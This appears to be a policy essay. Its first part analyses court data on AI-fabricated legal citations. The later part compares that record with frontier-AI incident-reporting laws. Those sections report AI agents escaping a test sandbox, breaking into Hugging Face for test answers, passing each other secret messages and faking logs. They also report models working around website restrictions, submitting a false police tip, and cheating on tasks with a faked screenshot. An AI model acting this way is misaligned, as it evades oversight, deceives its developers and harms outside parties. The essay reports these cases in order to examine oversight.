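The problems the rules neglect, needless concessions and growing caseloads, may do more harm in total than fabricated citations. A fabricated citation usually wastes some hours and embarrasses a lawyer, but a needless concession can lose a case the client should have won, perhaps without anyone ever knowing why. A growing caseload delays everyone, including people who have never used AI. Nobody has measured how often AI causes bad concessions or how much delay it adds, so the claim that these problems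 do more harm is plausible but unproven.

Courts had good reasons to begin with rules against citing invented cases. Anyone can easily check whether a case exists, and no lawyer can defend citing a fake one as a matter of interpretation. A rule against weak reasoning would be much harder to apply, and judges might end up punishing people for losing. A false precedent can also spread if a judge relies on it, as one did in Hannah Payne's case in Georgia.

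A fake citation also gives a judge good reason to read the rest of the document closely. In *Prososki v. Regan*, the fictitious cases appeared alongside many more errors about real authorities.

That warning will become less useful as more lawyers use tools that retrieve real cases. The *Farris* briefs cited no fictitious cases, and the judges' first clue was a file name that Howe could easily have changed.

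## Whether the rules have reduced errors

Court decisions about AI hallucinations multiplied in 2025 and seem to have become less frequent during 2026. Most published counts come from one database, which Damien Charlotin keeps at the Paris business school HEC. A fall in his numbers could mean rules and sanctions are working, but better software or changes in what people notice and record could also cause the fall.

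### What the database counts

Charlotin started the database in April 2025, when he was teaching students about the limits of language models and realised how little data there was on hallucinations. Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). He covers the United States best because its court records are easier to get.

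Charlotin includes a decision if the court discusses the use of AI more than in passing and finds or implies that someone relied on hallucinated material. An unproven accusation is not normally enough, though he uses his own judgement to include some decisions with alleged but unconfirmed AI use.

Many entries in Charlotin's list record only a warning or an order to explain, so the total is not a count of sanctions. One dispute can also appear twice, as the Florida appeal *Russell v. Mells* does under December 10, 2025.

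The database leaves out false citations that nobody noticed, those that a judge noticed but did not mention in a written decision, and those in decisions that are hard to find. In early June 2026 it listed 1,058 US cases, while Lexis had attached a warning about unverifiable citations to 889 and Westlaw to 797, according to UNC Law Library. The federal counts were close, at about 720, 673 and 645 respectively. The state counts differed more, at about 340, 216 and 152, so even the highest figure probably misses many cases.

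AI's role in an error is often inferred. The legal data company Vaquill (2026) downloaded the database on October 12 and found that only 117 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers listed an AI tool. Most of the others were marked "Implied" or "Unidentified". People also invented citations before chatbots existed, and Liu and colleagues cite a 2009 example from Puerto Rico. In Nebraska's *State v. Smith*, nobody has established where the false citations came from.

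### From 712 decisions to 2,334

Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported on December 29 that the database held about 712 decisions worldwide, some 90% of them from that year. By November 23, 2026, it held 2,334, of which 1,390 dated from 2026. The quarterly count fell 19% from the first quarter of 2026 to the third, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth.

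*Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (Langham, 2026) gives the US figures by year as of July 27. The table adds Vaquill's counts of lawyers for 2023 and 2024.

| Year of decision | US decisions | Lawyers | Self-represented litigants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11 | 4 | Not given |
| 2024 | 37 | 14 | Not given |
| 2025 | 524 | 208 | 308 |
| 2026, to July 27 | 668 | 256 | 405 |

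Judges and expert witnesses account for most of the remainder. The worldwide split is similar. Cheong and colleagues report that in April 2026 the database had 1,345 incidents, involving 803 self-represented litigants, 509 lawyers and 16 judges.

The figures for 2023 and 2024 are less reliable because Charlotin had to search for those decisions afterwards. Even so, he does not think the total is very large, "all things considered". US courts handle millions of cases a year. But the total is little help in estimating how often AI-assisted filings contain errors, because nobody knows how many such filings there are or how many false citations go unnoticed.

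### Recent quarters fill in later

The count for any period keeps growing after the period ends, because some decisions take months to reach the database. On May 25, Willison (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, found 20 decisions from May 2025. Two weeks later the count for May was 39, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025). Decisions issued in the last few days of May can explain only part of that increase.

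The same thing has since happened on a larger scale. Of the 2,334 decisions in the database, 1,390 are from 2026 and 944 are from earlier years, but the database held only about 712 in late December 2025. Charlotin therefore added about 230 older decisions later, which raised the count for those years by about a third.

The 2026 decline could be partly or entirely an effect of this delay. In May, Charlotin described a plateau of "around 350, 400 decisions a quarter", according to Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*. The first quarter had ended about two months earlier, and its count has since reached 462, at least 15% more than he estimated. The third quarter had also ended about two months before November 23, when its count was 376. If that count grows by 15%, it will reach about 434, almost exactly the second quarter's current figure. This estimate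 is rough because Charlotin was speaking loosely, but the apparent drop from spring to summer could easily disappear.

Another way to look for a slowdown is to compare how fast the whole database has grown, whatever the dates of the decisions.

| Period | Decisions added | Added per day |
|---|---|---|
| June 8 to December 29, 2025 | 563 | 2.8 |
| December 29, 2025, to October 10, 2026 | 1,472 | 5.2 |
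| October 10 to November 23, 2026 | 150 | 3.4 |

These figures suggest a slowdown, but one that began later than the spring, when the quarterly counts start to fall. US additions held steady at about 3.3 a day from the start of June to mid-October. The rate of additions also depends on how much time Charlotin spends on the database. In December 2025, when he was adding five or six cases a day, he told Bloomberg Government that the work was "really starting to feel a bit too much".

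Descriptions of the trend have changed quickly. On April 3, OPB reported Charlotin's view that the rate was still increasing. In June, Liu and colleagues called the growth steady, based partly on a chart of the cumulative total, which cannot fall. By November, Charlotin was explaining a decline.

### What could make the count fall

The number of recorded cases in a period is roughly

*N* × *h* × *u* × *d* × *r*

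*N* is the number of filings that people prepare with AI, and *h* is the share in which the AI supplies a false authority. *u* is the share of those that the filer fails to correct. *d* is the chance that someone notices an uncorrected error, and *r* is the chance that a court then writes about it and the decision reaches the database.

Better models make fewer errors, while rules and sanctions are mainly supposed to make people check for them. A database that records only the errors that get through cannot show whether a change came from better models or more checking.

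*N* has almost certainly been rising. A survey that Hicks cites found that 96% of summer associates, who are law students working at firms, used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that AI drafting is as common in San Francisco as Stanford HAI found it to be in Santa Clara County, though the figures leave out debt collection cases. Among federal complaints that self-represented litigants wrote without a standard form, *The New Pro Se* estimated that the AI-like share rose by a net 13.9 percentage points.

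If AI-assisted filings grew by 20% between the first and third quarters of 2026 while recorded cases really fell by 19%, recorded cases per AI-assisted filing would have fallen by 32%. Growing use therefore makes any real fall in cases more impressive, but it does not show what caused the fall.

### Rules and sanctions

It is probably too early to judge the newest rules from court decisions, because courts usually decide cases months after the filings in question. Castel's decision in *Mata v. Avianca* came almost four months after the brief, and the penalty in Delaware's *Leiske v. Kidd* came almost ten months after the filing. Florida's and Connecticut's statewide rules took effect in June 2026, so most decisions up to November probably concern documents filed before then. The Tenth Circuit's rule is not yet in force.

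Older rules have had time to work, but cases multiplied while they were in force. Cheong and colleagues mention more than 100 judges' orders on AI. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, observed that such filings had persisted despite standing orders, ethics opinions and training courses. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), the Fifth Circuit found that the problem had grown worse despite news stories and "judicial entreaties", and saw "no sign of abating".

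Continued cases do not prove that the rules failed, since there might have been more without them. Disclosure rules are unlikely to have prevented many errors where hardly anyone follows them, as in Canada's Federal Court. Rules that people know about may not prevent errors either. The federal court for southern Texas issued a standing order in May 2025 warning people to check AI output. In July, one of its judges, Marina Garcia Marmolejo, wrote about a lawyer whose brief cited only one real case, which the other side had supplied, though the lawyer may have filed the brief before the order.

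Lawyers do not appear to have improved more than self-represented litigants, although they should have if fear of punishment were the main cause of the decline. Lawyers can lose their licences and their reputations, and many rules apply only to them. But they accounted for 40% of US cases in 2025, 38% in 2026 up to July 27, and about 42% of the US cases that Charlotin added between then and October 12. Lawyers may have taken up AI faster than other people, which could hide an improvement.

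Penalties have not clearly become a greater threat. In Langham's figures, courts imposed monetary sanctions in 97 of 524 US cases from 2025, or 19%, and in 58 of 668 from 2026, or 9%. Referrals for discipline fell from 11% to 3%. Some recent cases were still awaiting a decision on penalties, so the 2026 percentages will probably rise. Very large awards, such as the $110,204 in fees and penalties that Vaquill lists for the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, get more publicity, but the median was $3,000 among US entries that involved lawyers and gave a dollar figure.

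Experiments suggest that warnings sometimes help. Scientific American describes a Boston University study in which researchers warned students that ChatGPT often summarises academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics. Students warned about sources checked the summaries significantly more often. The warning about mathematics had no significant effect, partly because some students trusted the tool's mathematical ability or were short of time.

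In a second experiment, at the Wharton business school, researchers gave participants feedback after each answer and paid them for correct ones. Both measures made people less likely to follow faulty AI advice, but did not stop them entirely. Neither study involved lawyers or court rules. A certificate resembles the warning in the first experiment. A fine does provide feedback, but only to one lawyer and long after the mistake. A firm that tests its lawyers with planted errors would be closer to the Wharton design.

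### Better models and tools

Charlotin attributes the decline largely to improved AI and considers hallucination "mostly a technical issue". Better AI would explain why lawyers' share of the cases has barely changed, since it helps everyone who uses it. The explanation is also plausible because many legal tools now retrieve real cases before writing an answer.

The best evidence against his view is the experiment by Liu and colleagues on free ChatGPT, in which the share of hallucinated citations rose from 1.23% in mid-2024 to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, a statistically significant increase (*p* = 0.001). The 92 prompts asked for documents resembling filings in which courts had found hallucinations. A citation counted as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if its name and reference belonged to different cases. For example, "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348" counted as hallucinated because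 that reference belongs to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum*. Real cases that were misdescribed did not count, so the full error rate would be higher.

Other courts had cited the typical case named by GPT-3.5 more than 500 times, compared with 105 times for one version of GPT-4o. A lawyer is less likely to recognise a fake case when the cases around it are obscure.

Better models alone do not explain the timing of the changes in recorded cases. ChatGPT's hallucination rate was lowest in mid-2024, but US cases rose from 37 in 2024 to 524 in 2025, probably because many more people were using AI. GPT-5.1 then had a higher hallucination rate in late 2025, and judges would have been ruling on documents written with it around the time recorded cases began to fall.

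But the experiment ended with GPT-5.1, so it cannot rule out a large improvement in 2026. It also did not test paid models or specialist legal tools, which many lawyers use. Repeating the same 92 requests with the free models of 2026 would be an easy way to test Charlotin's explanation, which would be much more convincing if those models rarely invented cases.

### Changes in detection and reporting

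Judges may now write about fewer of the false citations they find. In 2023 an invented case was unusual enough to deserve a full decision. By July 2025, Garcia Marmolejo complained that her busy court had "scant resources to spare" for finding AI errors, let alone surveying the growing case law on them. A judge that busy might simply ignore a false citation and decide the motion, and Charlotin would then have nothing to record. How often this happens is unknown.

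Courts have also pressed lawyers to check their opponents' citations, which should increase the count. The ABA Journal describes a September 2025 opinion in which a court refused to award sanctions to a party because the party had not alerted it to fabricated citations. That November, a Minnesota court found it "troubling" that a lawyer had not checked an opponent's citations. These decisions make it harder to attribute the whole decline to poorer detection, unless judges are writing about far fewer errors.

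The searches used to find cases can also change. In spring 2026 Westlaw reworded its notice about unverified citations, and the automatic alert that the UNC librarian used to track such cases stopped working. Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) mentions a proposal by Oliver Roberts, who also devised the hyperlink rule, that courts report every AI-related sanction to their administrative office. The count would then no longer depend on one researcher's searches, but it would still miss errors that went unnoticed or unpunished.

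Any real decline in errors is probably due more to better tools than to the rules. The evidence that tools helped is indirect, but it is stronger than the evidence that the rules did.

### Whether subtler errors are replacing fake cases

If lawyers are moving to tools that retrieve real cases, the number of recorded errors could fall even if the total did not, because the remaining mistakes are harder to notice.

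Some judges think this shift has begun. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the Fifth Circuit's remark in February that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes" or false statements of law. *Fletcher* itself was mostly about quotations. In the October figures that Demir cites, 42% of matters in the database involved misrepresented authority. But most matters can involve several kinds of error, and one overall percentage cannot show a trend.

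Two short periods in the database show no shift away from fabricated authorities. Of 50 entries dated December 3 to 15, 2025, eight recorded false quotations or misrepresentation without any fabricated authority. Of 50 dated January 9 to 23, 2026, only three did. Both periods came before the apparent decline, so they do not show what happened later. A better test would be to calculate the mix of error types for each quarter from the database, which anyone can download. Lexis plans to label suspected hallucinations by type, distinguishing invented citations from invented quotations or holdings.

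### The missing test

No published study appears to have measured whether a court's AI rule reduced errors. The obvious method is to compare courts that adopted a rule with similar courts that did not, before and after the adoption date:

effect of the rule = change in courts with the rule − change in courts without it

Suppose fabricated citations fell from 20 to 13 per 1,000 briefs in courts with a rule, and from 20 to 16 in courts without one. Better models and publicity affected every court, and would probably explain a drop of four in both groups. The rule would then explain the remaining drop of three in courts that had one.

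Federal districts with a single rule for the whole court, such as Hawaii and Nebraska, are better places to test whether rules reduce errors than districts where each judge decides. North Carolina's state trial districts could also be compared with one another. Denning's *Artificial Intelligence, Local Orders, and the Courts* found that only one of them, Cabarrus County, had an administrative order on AI, first adopted in July 2024.

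To measure whether a rule reduced errors, researchers would have to sort documents by filing date. The federal court in Kansas issued its standing order on January 28, 2026, and decided *Lexos Media v. Overstock*, a case about unchecked AI citations, on February 2. A comparison based on decision dates would count that case as an error made after the order, although the lawyers almost certainly filed the documents before it.

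Charlotin's database is also too small to show whether a district's rule reduced errors. Its roughly 720 federal cases by June 2026 average fewer than eight per district over three years. Even if a district averaged eight cases a year, chance would often move the count up or down by three, enough to hide the effect of a rule that prevented two. A rule might also encourage judges to look for errors and write about them, which would make the rule appear to increase errors.

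A random sample of filings would avoid both problems. Researchers could use a program like the one Liu and colleagues built to do most of the searching, then have a person check every citation it flags. If 2% of briefs contained a fabricated citation and a rule halved that share, they would need about 5,400 briefs from each of four groups (courts with and without the rule, before and after adoption) to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

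Courts that adopt rules may differ from those that do not. A court might adopt a rule after an unusually bad year and see fewer errors the next year anyway. Examining several years of filings from before each rule would help account for this. Lawyers who work in several districts may also carry the habit of checking their work from a court with a rule to one without, which would make the rule look less effective than it is. Looking separately at lawyers who work in only one district would help with this problem.

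The Tenth Circuit's rule offers a good opportunity to test whether such rules reduce errors, because it begins on a known date, January 1, 2027, and other federal appeals courts do not have one like it. Researchers can collect briefs filed before the rule at any time, since they remain in the court files.

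## What this record suggests for rules on frontier AI

Judges wrote most of their AI rules after lawyers had cited invented cases in court filings, whereas legislators wrote the main laws on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time) before any such system had caused a catastrophe. Legislators still started late. As of July 2025, only China and the European Union required companies to report incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

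### Laws that came before a catastrophe

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2025, took effect on January 1, 2026. According to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, developers of frontier models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

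New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois followed on July 6 with a law that requires outside audits, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as a significant step further. All three state laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and put heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

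The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving the most advanced general-purpose models without undue delay. A code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets the time limits. According to the law firm BCLP, a company has two days to report that its model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, lists what the reports must contain.

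| Law | Deadline for a first report | What the developer reports | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, whether it involved internal use | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | The same four items | In force from January 1, 2027 |
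| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | Report to the emergency agency and the attorney general | In force from January 1, 2027; audits from 2028 |
| EU, AI Act and code | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | Timeline, harm, chain of events, root cause and corrections; updates every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution | Enforceable since August 2, 2026 |

The EU's reports should be more useful than California's for preventing the next incident, because the EU requires developers to explain the cause, while a developer could meet California's requirements with a paragraph.

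### An incident that California's law did not cover

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that the agents were its own. It had switched off their usual safety filters and was testing their hacking skills in a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from the internet. The agents exploited a previously unknown software flaw to get online, then broke into Hugging Face to get the test answers. About 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

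On August 10 a California emergency official told a legislative hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had already explained why it might not. California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, as any of four events:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
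- a catastrophic risk materialises, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident;
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such deception, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, so only the last event could apply. Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but doubted that the break-in showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. In late August METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research published an investigation. Mission Local reports that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. This makes the case for deception much stronger than it was when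 the official spoke, but doesn't resolve the doubt about catastrophic risk.

A definition like this also makes the duty to report depend on information that, as Arnold and Llerena point out, a report is meant to produce. OpenAI would have needed to know whether its agents had deceived it, and how dangerous that was, before it had a duty to report.

The earlier prediction was that court rules would address the visible features of the incident that prompted them. California's law has the opposite fault. Legislators wrote it around imagined catastrophes involving dozens of deaths or a billion dollars in damage, but the first serious incident was a theft of test answers. A rule written before any incident may therefore fail to cover the first one.

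The three states also avoided the inconsistent requirements that lawyers complained about in the federal courts. But because the states' definitions match, any gap in one appears in all three. Federal judges who wrote different certificates could at least compare them.

European law worked somewhat better. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in, and *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the break-in was reportable, though future incidents may not be. In Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI filed no formal report on a separate incident known as RubyGems. The article adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. In October the EU was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic, and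 Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. The Commission was still questioning the two companies in late November (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

### What companies did after their own incidents

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July 30 and September 9 in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic called the behaviour misaligned, meaning contrary to what its developers intended, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment in the four incidents.

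On October 9 Anthropic reported more unintended model actions, this time on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. The company's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) explains that in most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

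One of these actions shows how long a small failure can go unnoticed. In July a Claude model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website on unsolved murders. The police marked it as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026).

None of the US deadlines would have shortened that delay. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers an incident, and New York's 72 hours start when it has grounds for a reasonable belief that one has occurred, so a company that doesn't look for incidents can stay silent without missing a deadline. Rule 11 is stricter because it requires lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry before they sign. The EU's code is closer to Rule 11, since signatories must watch for incidents in media reports, research papers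 and incident databases, and give outsiders a clear way to report them.

Like Judge Starr's standing order, Anthropic's suspension of internet access was a quick decision that binds only the people under one authority. It addresses the problem more directly than most standing orders did, because it removed the connection through which Anthropic's models had reached real websites, whereas Judge Starr asked lawyers to promise to check AI output. However, a test without the internet may reveal less about how a model behaves with it, and Anthropic can restore access at any time.

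According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI also reacted, pausing some internal work on an upcoming model, Astra, until it had stronger security. It then asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI seems to have changed its position because of the break-in at Hugging Face, after two years of argument had failed to persuade it.

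### A false citation and a break-in compared

| | Fabricated citations in court | Failures of frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 2,334 recorded decisions on AI hallucinations by November 23, 2026 | A small number of disclosed break-ins in 2026, and many lesser failures in tests |
| Severity | Wasted hours and costs, occasionally a lost case | From a tip marked as spam to, potentially, mass deaths |
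| Visibility | The brief is in the court file and anyone can look up the case | The developer holds the logs; outsiders see only what reaches them |
| Reversibility | A judge can strike the brief or correct the ruling | A company can repair a server, but nobody can undo deaths or recall stolen weights |
| Who bears the duty | The person who signs the document | The company that trained the model |

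People can learn faster from failures that happen more often. If courts record about 400 cases a quarter, chance typically moves the count by about 20, the square root of 400. A rule that cut cases by a fifth would remove 80, a noticeable drop, though other causes could still explain it. If developers disclosed ten break-ins a year, chance would move the count by about three, and a rule that prevented two would have no visible effect.

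The problem is far worse for catastrophes. Suppose the chance of one is either 1% a year or 0.1% a year. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe would be 90.4% (0.99¹⁰) in the first case and 99.0% (0.999¹⁰) in the second. Regulators would therefore learn almost nothing from a quiet decade about which figure was right, even though one is ten times the other.

### Which frontier failures are like false citations

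Some failures of frontier models are frequent, mild and easy to check. Arnold and Llerena recount METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. One model, told to update a web app, produced a screenshot of a fake version instead. An engineer can expose this by opening the app, much as a judge can expose a fake case by searching for it. Claude's attempts to get around website restrictions are failures of the same kind.

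Developers could learn more from their agents' failures than courts have learned from errors in AI-assisted briefs, because developers can record every run of an agent, while courts have no error rate for those briefs. Developers could publish the number of workarounds per 1,000 runs for each new model. A change in that rate after a new safeguard would be much better evidence of the safeguard's effect than a change in the number of court decisions is of a court rule's effect.

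Unlike the failures in this record, thefts of model weights, help with biological weapons and a lasting loss of control are rare or have not happened, and a single case could do damage that no later rule would repair. Break-ins such as the one at Hugging Face fall somewhere in between. The damage there was limited, but the agents got out of a sandbox, coordinated and altered their logs, all of which a more dangerous system would also need to do.

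It would therefore make sense to treat such break-ins as near misses, as aviation does with aircraft that almost collide. Arnold and Llerena propose that developers report events that are unexpected, that indicate advanced abilities in areas such as biology and hacking, or that expose safety and security failures, whether or not anyone is harmed. They would let companies anonymise and combine reports of less urgent events. They also want companies to report regularly on the models they use internally, which are often more capable than any on sale and may have fewer safeguards.

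California's current rules make it harder to learn from AI incidents. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and companies may redact trade secrets even from the version that legislators see, as CalMatters (2025) reported. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary each year, but if only two or three incidents qualify, a summary that hides the companies and the details will contain very little. By contrast, Damien Charlotin could build his database of court cases because judges publish decisions with names, dates and the offending citations.

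### Reporting one's own failures

Incident reporting has the same weakness as the disclosure rules in Canada's Federal Court, where lawyers declared AI use in three or four of almost 28,000 filings. Whoever has the duty to disclose decides whether it applies, and others have trouble detecting when something goes undisclosed. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs a California legislative committee on privacy, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

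There are only a few frontier developers, so a regulator could question each of them every month, which no judge could do with every lawyer who might have used ChatGPT. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after gaining enforcement powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers also have many employees who may know about an incident. California's SB 53 protects some of them if they report dangers, but it doesn't protect outside evaluators, as LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions. Illinois will require large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting process.

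Experience with lawyers suggests punishing failure to disclose a mistake more heavily than the mistake itself. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* does roughly this. It allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones when a large developer fails to report an incident, makes a misleading safety statement or breaks its own safety framework. Having an incident is not itself a violation. The European Commission has also made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, although the firm was unsure whether this would hold in practice.

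New York's fines are small for the companies concerned. A large developer has revenue of more than $500 million, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of that. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the EU can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, and can restrict access to a model. For a company with revenue of $500 million, 3% would be $15 million. Losing customers may hurt a developer more than either fine, as losing clients does for lawyers, but only if the failure becomes public.

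### Published safety claims as certificates

A frontier developer's published safety claims resemble the certificates that judges ask lawyers to sign. Under the state laws, a large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. New York requires the developer to follow the framework and forbids materially false statements about it, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. That exception is much like Rule 11, which does not punish a lawyer for being wrong after a reasonable inquiry.

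The first difference is that judges write the certificates lawyers sign, while a developer writes its own framework. SB 53 requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks, in the words of a California State Assembly analysis, but it sets no standard for how well they must do it. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Nolan (2026), OpenAI disputed this and said the relevant language in its framework was ambiguous. A lawyer who certifies that every cited case exists could not use that defence. Because a developer is bound by what it promises, it has a reason to promise less or be vague.

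A second accusation came in September. The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). A missing document is as easy to notice as a missing certificate, but a weak one is much harder to challenge. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

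METR's review of an Anthropic risk report shows how an outside check can add to a developer's own assessment. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour by its models was low. In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

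The legal equivalent would be a brief that reaches the right result but cites cases that do not support it. A court could still accept the result. The reasons matter more for a developer, because a claim based on a model's limited ability no longer holds when the next model is more capable, while a claim based on good safeguards might.

METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the published report would have been too reassured, however carefully they read it.

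### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Independent checking of this kind is expanding. On October 15 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) says the company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November OpenAI agreed terms with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each working within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays, according to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

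An investigation's scope matters at least as much as the right to publish its findings. When METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI limited them to events between June 26 and July 13, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI told Mission Local that the report was good but hardly discussed OpenAI's organisational failures. By contrast, Judge Castel's inquiry in *Mata v. Avianca* was useful largely because he could ask the lawyers what they knew and when.

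In court, the person checking citations is usually the opponent, who wants to find a mistake. A bank examiner works for a regulator and does not need the bank's invitation. The evaluator METR, by contrast, had access to OpenAI because OpenAI granted it. An evaluator who hopes to return has some reason to be tactful, even if nobody asks for tact.

Illinois has gone furthest towards making such checks compulsory. From January 1, 2028, large developers there must pay for a yearly audit by an outside firm, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. Developers must publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the report and give the state the full text on request, according to Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The audit covers compliance with the law, including the company's own framework, so a developer that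 followed a weak framework might still pass.

Redactions would do less harm if readers could tell where they were. New York's law requires developers to describe and justify anything they remove from their published safety documents, and to keep the unredacted versions for five years. Developers could apply the same rule to evaluators' reports without revealing secrets.

### Where the comparison with courts breaks down

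LoDuca and Schwartz tried to hide what had happened, but the fabricated citation remained in the court file, where anyone could check it. In the OpenAI incident, the agents altered some of the records that investigators would use, a problem that no court rule on AI has had to deal with. A check on a frontier model may therefore need evidence that the model cannot access, such as logs on a separate system.

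There is also no database where people can look up whether a model is safe, as they can look up a court case on CourtListener. Two honest people who look up a case will agree on whether it exists, whereas METR and Anthropic looked at much of the same evidence about misalignment and reached the same conclusion for different reasons. Requiring a company's chief executive to certify that a model is safe would make that person accountable, but it would not give them a way to find out whether the model is safe.

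Victims are also a less reliable source of warning. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it first, much as Avianca's lawyers noticed that the cited cases could not be found. But the Philadelphia police had no reason to connect a spam tip with an AI company. A failure that stays inside a laboratory, such as a model deceiving its monitors during internal work, may have no outside victim.

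The most important difference between court rules and rules on frontier AI is what can happen before a bad rule is fixed. The early court orders had obvious flaws. Starr's certificate came too early in the case, Boyko's exemption came to cover the wrong tools, and Fuentes decided that his order was unnecessary. These mistakes were tolerable because each false citation did limited harm and was usually discovered in time to correct it. A weak rule on stolen model weights, by contrast, might look adequate until it failed.

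### Whether to wait for evidence

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, calls this an "evidence dilemma". Acting too early can entrench ineffective policies, while acting too late can leave people exposed to serious harm. The report presents SB 53 as a partial solution because the law makes companies disclose evidence that can inform later rules. Its title phrase comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which set out principles for regulating frontier AI without holding back innovation.

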